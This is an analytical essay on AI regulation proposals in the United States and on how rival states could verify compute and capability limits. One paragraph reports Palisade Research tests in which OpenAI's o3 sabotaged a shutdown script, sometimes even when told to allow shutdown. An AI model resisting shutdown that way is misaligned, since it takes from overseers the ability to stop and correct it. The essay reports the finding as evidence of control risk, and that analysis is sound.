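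Even full compliance with the commitments would not stop a company from developing a more capable model. An auditor might conclude that a model was unsafe, but the company would decide how to respond. The audits could still be useful later, because a cap on research compute or a waiting period would need outsiders who already know how the companies work. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering making the commitments binding.

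The administration also has a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models, which supports an executive order of 2 June. It had not published the framework by 9 September, when Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked Trump to do so. Until the administration publishes it, outsiders cannot judge whether the reviews could hold back a model.

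### Proposals in Congress

In September 2025, Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a narrower bill than their 2023 framework. It would require anyone developing a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to join a Department of Energy testing programme and hand over code, training data and weights on request. Developers who did not comply would be barred from deploying the model and fined at least $1 million a day.

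The bill sets no standard that a model must pass, although Reason (2025), a libertarian magazine, described it as requiring "testing and approval". The department would send the company a report on the risks it found, and the company could then deploy the model whatever the report said. Deployment means giving access to someone outside the developer's custody, so the ban would never apply to internal use. The minimum fine of $1 million a day is also small for a leading company. It would add less than 1 per cent to what Anthropic was spending on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026.

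The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would do more to prepare for limits on frontier AI than to impose them. Within 360 days, the energy secretary would have to recommend a permanent oversight system to Congress, including licensing requirements and ways to monitor AI hardware. The bill's programme would also develop options for controlling superintelligence, up to nationalisation. For this reason, MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025) supports the bill as a foundation for later rules, despite some small flaws.

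Representatives Jay Obernolte, Scott Franklin and Lori Trahan proposed the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office, it would let the commerce secretary suspend the development, release or internal use of a model after finding that the model presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, renewable only on a new finding. The company could demand a hearing at which the secretary would have to justify the order. Violations would cost up to $10 million a day, and deliberate ones would be crimes.

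This power would apply inside a company, but only in an emergency. A large improvement over the previous model would not by itself count as one, however quickly the new model helped to produce a successor. For routine oversight, the biggest developers would each have to hire a private verification organisation licensed by the government. It would judge whether the developer had reduced catastrophic risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh the remaining risk. A developer that expected its model to cure diseases could therefore argue for accepting a lot of risk. Because the verifiers would depend on AI companies for business, the bill requires a congressional watchdog to report every year on whether they are independent in practice.

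In September, Senate negotiators were working on a separate bill that would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks and let the government block the release of unsafe models. Companies could challenge a block in federal court, according to a Reuters report relayed in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The negotiators had not settled how much power the government would have or who would run the tests. That month, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a simpler rule, a ban on superintelligence (Roll Call, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026). A ban would avoid case-by-case decisions, but the law would have to define superintelligence.

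None of these proposals is law. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Democrats take control of both chambers in January and have promised to make AI a priority. Steven Cohen, a public affairs professor at Columbia University, told Newsweek he expects the Trump administration to veto whatever they pass.

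### Amodei's five principles

Amodei's outline for legislation would give the government more power over leading developers than any of these bills except an outright ban. Newsweek's account, Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, describes the five principles:

- **Risk assessment.** A company would assess the risks whenever it began training a frontier model or started using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
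- **Testing.** Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test every frontier model for dangers such as help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control.
- **Embedded evaluators.** Outside experts would work inside each company with "roughly employee-like access" to its safety practices.
- **A speed limit on self-improvement.** This could take the form of a waiting period before a new model helps to build the next.
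- **Pacing.** The law would moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

Under the testing principle, the government could block a model's training and internal use, as well as its sale, if the model posed an "unacceptable risk to the public". A release licence would not cover training or internal use. The proposal is closer to a power to block than to a licence, because Amodei does not propose that companies wait for permission before each training run. Its effect would depend largely on how the law defined unacceptable risk and whether officials could recognise it early enough to act.

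Embedded evaluators with an employee's access can see a company train a model and put it to work within weeks, which an inspector who visits once a year may miss. Amodei writes that Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators voluntarily. They would still need permission to tell the government what they find, and Anthropic's redactions to METR's assessment show that this permission is not guaranteed.

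Amodei concedes that voluntary measures cannot replace a law, because one company that refused to cooperate could endanger everyone.

### Would licensing protect the incumbents?

Opponents of licensing say it would mostly keep newcomers out. Many compliance costs are fixed, because a company needs lawyers, security staff and testers however many models it sells. If a licence cost $20 million a year, a start-up with a budget of $100 million would spend a fifth of it on compliance. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in a single quarter of 2026, and $20 million would be about 0.05% of a year's spending at that rate. Delays also hurt a start-up more if it has only one model to sell.

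According to Axios, Trump adviser David Sacks called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that serves the companies it is supposed to control. Two months earlier, Sacks had told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down if they wanted to, without asking for anything in return (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). He wants product liability, rather than a system of approvals, to discipline AI companies. He described fears about AI as "becoming a panic" in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*.

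Liability does not require companies to get permission, and it gives those that expect lawsuits a reason to test their products. But it is a weak limit on capability because it applies only when a model causes harm. A company could keep improving its models internally and pay only if something went wrong. If the catastrophe were large enough, no company could pay for the damage.

Some critics share Sacks' suspicion of the companies but want more regulation. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but objects to letting the leading company set the pace. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, thinks Trump is foolish to reject regulation, but also does not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it. Both object to the companies writing the rules, an objection that an independent agency could address.

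Applying the rules only to the largest developers is a fairly good answer to the problem of fixed costs. Ball and Ramakrishnan estimate that only five to ten American companies build frontier systems, at a cost of hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, so a spending threshold could exempt everyone else. They take no position on how strict the rules should be. The FRONTIER Act partly follows this approach. Its middle tier would cover developers that spend at least $1 billion on AI over three years, and its top tier those that spend at least $10 billion. At $20 million a year, compliance would cost a company just entering the middle tier about 6 per cent of its AI spending. California and New York also reserve their heaviest duties for companies with more than $500 million in revenue.

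The laws adopted so far therefore give little support to the claim that regulation drives out newcomers. They fit another kind of regulatory capture, in which rules are too weak to constrain the leading developers. New York dropped a ban and reduced penalties, which is consistent with that kind of capture, although Governor Hochul's stated reason was that the original bill was not specific enough.

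A licensing rule that covers only large companies does little to stop capabilities from spreading to smaller ones. If methods improve sixfold a year, a model that takes $600 million of compute to train this year would take $100 million next year, and a smaller company could then build it without a licence. California's legislators acknowledged in SB 53 that smaller companies' models might become dangerous and require another law.

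A strict licence for new training runs could still favour incumbents if it exempted their existing models. They could keep selling those models and using them for research, while a newcomer would need permission to train its first comparable one. The Non-Proliferation Treaty's 1967 cut-off date similarly protected the existing nuclear powers. A regulator could avoid this by applying the same safety test to models already in use.

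### Export controls

Chip export controls are the closest parallel to nuclear non-proliferation. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China since October 2022, though it has changed the rules several times. Exporters need a licence for restricted sales, but American developers can buy the same chips for domestic data centres without one. The controls resemble the Non-Proliferation Treaty's restrictions on supplying nuclear material and equipment, except that China never agreed to them and the United States promised nothing in return.

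Export controls seem to slow Chinese developers. China has roughly a ninth as much compute as the United States. If training compute grows about fourfold a year and methods improve sixfold, a developer with the same methods as the leader but a ninth of the compute reaches each level of capability about eight months later. The controls explain only part of that delay, since American companies would probably have bought more chips than Chinese ones even without them.

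Chinese companies can also catch up by developing more efficient methods, making their own chips, renting restricted chips abroad, smuggling them in, or distilling American models. Amodei wants to block China's remote access to data centres, crack down on distillation, and protect model weights and secret methods from theft.

Export controls don't block any of the ways leading American developers can improve their models. They may even speed these developers up slightly, since chips that a manufacturer cannot sell to China are available to customers elsewhere. The controls therefore slow the spread of capability but not its improvement at the frontier.

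Amodei argues for combining export controls with domestic regulation because a longer lead would let American companies slow down without China overtaking them. An eight-month lead could cover a waiting period of 60 to 90 days. But the companies could equally use the lead to get further ahead, and export controls alone give them no reason to slow down.

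## Whether rival states could agree on and check a capability limit

A limit on how capable AI models may become would need the consent of both the United States and China, whereas the United States can restrict chip exports on its own. Neither country would rely for long on the other's word, so the prospects for a capability limit depend on what inspectors could observe and what other information they would learn in the process.

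### Why rivals so rarely limit their arms

Governments spent about $2.7 trillion on their militaries in 2016, or 2.2 per cent of the world's output. Rivals could often save much of this money by agreeing to limit arms, yet they seldom do. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, find that the usual explanation, fear of secret cheating, is incomplete, because a country can prove that it is complying by letting inspectors in. But inspectors who visit a base to look for banned weapons may also learn how to attack it.

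Monitoring therefore has to reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting country would gain more by attacking or rearming than by keeping the agreement. If τ is the chance of detecting a secret programme in a given period, an agreement is possible only if some value of τ satisfies both conditions:

τ_min ≤ τ ≤ τ_max.

The minimum depends on how tempting it is to cheat. In Coe and Vaynman's model, leaving out the discounting of future gains, a country complies if

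[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k.

Here λ is the chance that a secret programme succeeds within the period, G is the gain from success, k is the programme's cost, and S is the saving from the agreement, which the cheat loses if the other side finds out. Suppose S is 10, G is 40 and k is 1. If the programme has a 10 per cent chance of success in each period, monitoring must detect it at least 22 per cent of the time. If the chance of success is 20 per cent, the figure rises to about 63 per cent, so a technology that a country can develop quickly in secret needs much closer monitoring.

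How much inspection a state can accept depends on what other secrets are near the inspected sites. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing the material for nuclear bombs with a ban on turning that material into bombs. Reactors and enrichment plants are large and few. Bomb-making could go on at many military bases and pass for ordinary explosives testing, so inspectors would need access to all those bases.

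Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might expose its military weaknesses, while France would not trust limits on Germany without them. States could agree to limit battleships because spies could keep track of them. Coe and Vaynman find the same trade-off between checking compliance and exposing weaknesses in the Cold War, when most agreements covered weapons that each side could monitor from outside.

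The MIRV case fits this theory badly, because the White House opposed a ban that its own advisers thought it could monitor from outside. Inspection terms matter only if governments want a limit, and domestic politics can affect whether they do. Vaynman has since argued that uncertainty from leadership changes or social unrest can make arms control possible, according to New Books Network's summary of *Enemies in Agreement* (2026).

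### Is AI in the "dead zone"?

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) explains why the trade-off is worse for some technologies than for others. Its severity depends on how easily an observer can tell military uses from civilian ones, and on how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology, since inspectors of a widely used technology see more that has nothing to do with the agreement. Vaynman and Volpe tested this on 24 technologies, several of which changed category over time.

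| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use is easy to recognise** | Long-range missiles since 1970: agreements with several kinds of monitoring | Warships and aircraft: agreements with little or no intrusive inspection |
| **Military use looks civilian** | Nuclear technology: agreements with intrusive inspection | Cyber weapons, drones, satellites since 1970: almost no agreements |

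Vaynman and Volpe describe a "dead zone" for arms control, where a technology's military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart and the technology is widely used in both sectors. The only agreement they found in this zone is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors.

Technologies can enter or leave this zone. An attempt to freeze missile numbers failed in 1964, when the Soviet Union used the same rockets and launch sites for weapons and space flight. By the early 1970s it kept its missiles, but not its space rockets, in silos, so the United States stopped demanding inspections. Satellites moved in the opposite direction. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it, and three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989. Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked to put the American Space Shuttle on the list of banned weapons.

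Vaynman and Volpe applied the theory to AI in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from the research organisation RAND. They put AI in the dead zone and reject the popular idea of an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency. An inspector at a nuclear power station learns little about the country's army, but checking an AI model would probably require disclosing its algorithms, training data and intended uses. They propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would make military AI recognisable, for example through watermarks or separate hardware. The cartel might make later agreements on weapons easier, but it would not limit how capable AI becomes.

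Military and civilian AI models do look alike, and the same model can plan deliveries or drone attacks. But a capability limit would apply to both uses, so inspectors would not have to tell them apart. They would have to distinguish forbidden training from permitted computing, which is hard but depends on what the machines are doing rather than what someone intends. However, both countries would give up civilian benefits as well as military ones, so they would need a stronger reason to agree.

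The premise about secrets applies more to some parts of AI than to others. An inspector counting chips would learn how many there are and perhaps the layout of the building. An inspector reading a leading company's training code could learn a method worth months of progress and remember it. American inspectors at the Soviet missile plant in Votkinsk could not acquire a missile by memorising what they saw. Inspecting data centres that also serve armed forces or intelligence agencies could expose further secrets.

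The 24 technologies that Vaynman and Volpe studied support the conclusion about AI only by analogy. The two researchers left out technologies that only improve other weapons, and they describe AI as mainly a technology of that type. The historical cases still suggest that an agreement should rely on chips rather than code as far as possible.

### Checking chips and training runs

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, MIRI researchers Scher and Thiergart (2024) work out how the United States and China might check each other if each was prepared to spend billions of dollars on evasion. They start with the location of the chips. Each country would declare its AI data centres, and inspectors would then count the chips and install cameras to make sure that nobody moved them.

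Tracking AI chips needs no new technology, but millions of them already exist, and Scher and Thiergart knew of no central record of them. New chips are easier to track because they come from fewer than 20 factories. Scher and Thiergart suggest tracking chips from the factory instead of searching for secret data centres, which can look like ordinary ones. Several small data centres can also train one model together, so finding only the largest would not be enough.

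Chips could eventually report their location. A chip would answer signals from servers in known places, and the delay would show its maximum distance from each server. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds is at most about 1,000 kilometres away. Each chip would sign its answers with a secret key. Anyone who extracted the key could make another device impersonate the chip, and Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips could resist tampering by a capable government. They estimated that secure new chips were at least two years away. A tamper-proof processor attached to existing chips might take one to two years to develop and another year to produce and install.

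Once inspectors know where the chips are, they need to know what the chips are being used for. A data centre could keep a register of every job, and inspectors could rerun a sample of the jobs on computers that both countries trust. They would aim to show that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a forbidden run. The lower the limit, the more chip-hours they would have to account for. If each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 100,000 chips provide 216 million chip-hours in 90 days, and a run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 69 million. Inspectors could rule out such a run by accounting for just over 68 per cent of the hours. To rule out a run of 10²⁴ operations, the ceiling in MIRI's draft treaty, they would have to account for 99.7 per cent.

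A cruder method would restrict the connections between chips. Chips training a model together must exchange huge amounts of data, while answering questions in text requires very little. Inspectors could divide a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. The chips could still serve customers but could not efficiently join a large training run, and inspectors would not need to see any code. The chips could also still generate practice attempts for reinforcement learning elsewhere, so this method suits a limit on pretraining better than a limit on overall capability.

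A country might also want to test its rival's models. Secure areas on some chips could run an agreed test without showing either side the other's data, and could confirm that the tested model was the one in use. Running the test this way would not make it better at finding dangerous abilities.

Scher and Thiergart conclude that countries could probably verify many agreements even at short notice, given enough political will. Most of the methods they describe still need years of development, but they say greater access for inspectors can often make up for missing technology. According to Coe and Vaynman's theory, however, cameras and physical inspections that make violations easier to detect also make the inspected country more likely to consider the agreement too dangerous to accept.

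### Checking research

A cap on training compute becomes less effective as training methods improve, so a lasting limit would also have to cover research. Scher lists 28 ways to check restrictions on research and considers whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work the best ways to find secret projects. Perhaps tens of thousands of people could advance frontier AI, few enough for governments to interview many of them. Governments could also offer whistleblowers money and asylum for their families. An American securities programme has paid whistleblowers more than $2 billion since 2010.

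Known AI companies would face closer checks. Auditors could work at the companies full time, as inspectors have done at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. An AI system could also read all of a company's code and report only suspected violations. This could ease the trade-off between transparency and security, because human inspectors would see few of the company's secrets. But both countries would have to trust the AI system and be sure that the company showed it everything.

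Inspectors could also look for unfamiliar methods in training runs on declared chips. A secret laboratory might invent a better method with very few chips, but it would need a large cluster to get the full benefit. If inspectors watched all large clusters, the laboratory could not use its method on one without exposing it.

Scher guesses that making the research illegal would cut research effort to between 1 and 10 per cent of its former level, but calls the figure speculative. Secret data centres are the most serious gap. A secret project has to recruit people who might talk as long as AI research needs human experts, but it will need only computers once AI systems can do the research themselves. Companies are moving towards automated research, so the best detection methods may be weakest when governments most need them. Scher is unsure how easy verification would be and warns that governments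 could misuse some of the methods for repression.

### Less time to respond

Detection is useful only if the other country can still do something about the violation. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models how long it would have. A leader and a follower agree to stop improving their AI, and one of them may secretly continue. The follower advances by its own research and by diffusion, which means learning from the leader's methods:

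follower's monthly progress = own research + 0.106 × gap.

Diffusion slows as the gap closes, because there is less left to copy. Gan assumes that the follower starts six months behind and that diffusion supplies 81 per cent of its initial progress. If only the leader stops, the follower takes 12 months to catch up.

While both countries observe a pause, the gap between their models stays the same, but Gan assumes that their computing power keeps doubling every six months. A follower that starts cheating later therefore has more chips for secret research and catches up faster. As the pause continues, the time to respond shrinks even though both countries are complying.

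Gan then asks how much monitoring would deter the follower. Both countries receive a payoff of 2.5 from cooperating and 1.0 from racing. A country that cheats successfully receives 3.2, but if its rival finds out in time, the race resumes and the cheat gets only 1.0. If q is the chance of timely detection, cheating does not pay when

2.5 ≥ 1.0 × q + 3.2 × (1 − q),

which requires q to be at least 32 per cent. The less time there is to respond, the more intensive monitoring must be to reach that figure. But monitoring costs money, and neither country will spend more on it than the 1.5 it gains by cooperating. At the cost Gan chose, this allows at most 0.056 expected detections a month.

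| Month of the pause | Time the follower needs to catch up | Detections a month needed to deter it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.032 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 0.044 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 0.054 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 0.067 |

The monitoring needed to deter cheating becomes too expensive 18.9 months into the pause, when the follower's time to catch up falls below 6.89 months. After that, monitoring could still deter cheating, but the countries would no longer both choose to pay for it.

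That date is sensitive to the inputs:

| Change to the example | Last month in which both would cooperate |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| A country needs two months to restart its programme | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never |

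Gan invented the payoffs and the cost of monitoring, and says that 18.9 months is not an estimate of how long a treaty would last. With deterrence at this level, a country that cheated would still succeed 68 per cent of the time. The example treats being overtaken during the pause as a decisive loss, although the leader in the simulation restarts and still reaches the most advanced level first. It also assumes that the follower always has 12 months to respond if the leader cheats. If that time shrank as well, cooperation could end after 12.4 months.

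The example includes the cost of monitoring but not the loss of secrets that monitoring reveals. Including that loss would shorten the agreement further. The date is less convincing than the general mechanism, which is that a pause becomes harder to enforce each month if it lets both countries keep buying chips. In Gan's model, freezing computing power as well would stop the time to respond from shrinking, although hidden chips and better methods could still shorten it in practice. This matters for the AI Futures Project's Plan A, in which the United States and China would pause for five years.

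### How an agreement would end

Neither country is likely to sign a limit without knowing how it could leave. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) reviewed the exit terms of earlier treaties, including the ABM Treaty, the first START treaty and the Washington Naval Treaty. None of them set conditions for ending the treaty once it had achieved its purpose. Most of the terms covered members that wanted to leave early. START required six months' notice and a statement of the "extraordinary events" that justified leaving, while the naval treaty required two years' notice but no reason.

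Finke considers a five-year cap on training compute between China and the NATO countries. During that time, a new organisation would work out the conditions for raising the cap, which would have to cover AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the members could not agree, they could extend the cap for two years or end it.

The conditions for lifting the cap would be hard to write. A fixed date is easy to check but doesn't depend on whether AI has become safe, and companies could spend the last months preparing to race. A period without accidents would be weak evidence about stronger models, and anyone who wanted to keep the cap could cause an accident. Expert approval would address safety most directly, but governments might not accept the experts' judgment. Finke would therefore leave the details until researchers know more. But that would delay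 the hardest negotiation until just before the cap was due to expire.

A member could leave early with four months' notice if, for example, a country outside the agreement was about to catch up. Finke chose four months because that is roughly the shortest time in which anyone has built a frontier data centre. This is short compared with the naval treaty's notice period, but withdrawing openly gives a member little of the advantage of cheating secretly, because the other members can start preparing the same day. The five-year term is harder to reconcile with Gan's results, unless the agreement also limits the growth of computing power or monitoring becomes much cheaper.

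### The argument from competition with China

American opponents of a limit usually argue that China would overtake the United States. Parrack, writing for the research organisation Forethought, thinks America's advantage in computing power gives it room to slow down even without an agreement. A leading American company has about 3.5 times as much computing power as its Chinese counterpart. Parrack estimates that this would make its research about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. The American company could therefore match the Chinese company's pace with a fraction of its own chips and use the rest for safety, security and serving customers.

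The United States has about nine times as much computing power as China. If China used half of its computing power for research and the United States used the same absolute amount, the United States would have 17 times as much left for running AI systems in the economy and the military. Parrack adds that a lead matters little if China can steal the models, so time spent securing them may protect the American position better than another few months of progress.

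This is a good answer to the claim that any slowdown would give China the lead, but it depends on export controls still working and on China not pooling its chips in one project while American companies keep theirs separate. The same advantage could make an agreement harder to reach, because freezing chips at a ratio of nine to one would put China in the position that the Soviet Union refused to accept in 1964.

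Gan's simulations also suggest that the form of a slowdown matters. In their pessimistic starting scenario, a full-speed race between the two countries has an 80 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe. If only the leader has to do its research with older models, the danger from its own AI falls but the total risk rises to 87 per cent. This rule slows the leader most at the end, when the follower can catch up with very capable and less safe systems. Limiting the leader's capability research to 5 per cent of its compute and holding its safety research at 25 per cent lowers the total risk to 41 per cent. That result assumes that the danger from the follower ends once the leader finishes. If it doesn't, the total risk is 86 per cent, compared with 99 per cent for the race. A waiting period that binds only American companies might therefore do harm, at least under conditions like these.

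In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) reject both an agreement and a slowdown. They argue that China and the United States want incompatible world orders, and that an agreement on AI would not change this. They expect that American courts would enforce a treaty against American companies, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies ignored it. They cite Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles and the Soviet record of cheating. They also argue that China would gain by slowing everyone else because it is behind in advanced models and chips. They want the United States to move as fast as possible and, with its allies, to deny China chips, chipmaking tools, cloud computing and expertise.

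Cheating is a real danger, as the secret Soviet germ weapons programme showed. Dodge and Hochberg's claim that nobody could verify an AI agreement is less convincing. They say that computing time cannot be inspected or capped, yet their own strategy depends on controlling who gets the chips. A government that can trace chips well enough to keep them from China could use some of the same methods to check an agreement. Dodge and Hochberg admit that smuggling and cloud rental already undermine chip controls, which is a problem for both their strategy and an agreement.

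They also worry about AI systems that resist human control, citing tests by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs. When researchers explicitly told it to allow the shutdown, it still sabotaged the script in 7 of 100 runs. If that danger is serious, staying ahead of China does not remove it, because an American company could lose control of its own model.

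Amodei's position lies between Parrack's and theirs, since he rejects a general halt but thinks international coordination is worth seeking. Finke notes that at the 2026 World Economic Forum, Amodei and Hassabis both favoured slower development but doubted that an international agreement was feasible. Amodei's plan for American companies could not support a long slowdown unless China eventually joined or fell much further behind.

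### Diplomacy in December 2026

The United States and China had no agreement limiting AI capability in early December 2026. In July 2025 China's premier, Li Qiang, presented a global action plan for AI and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization based in Shanghai. Dodge and Hochberg say the plan covers international cooperation, technology sharing and governance frameworks, and see it as an attempt to let Beijing write the rules. The American plan published the same month aimed to win the AI race. The White House Accord covers only American companies, and the dialogue that the three presidents promised in Shenzhen concerns nuclear risks.

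Britain is trying to start with broader principles. In *We need to draw a line in the sand*, a statement from his office on 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial use. According to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*, Burnham indicated that these principles should come before a British AI law. The Compact's announced subjects do not include a ceiling on capability, but disclosure and independent checks would give governments some of the experience they would need to enforce one.
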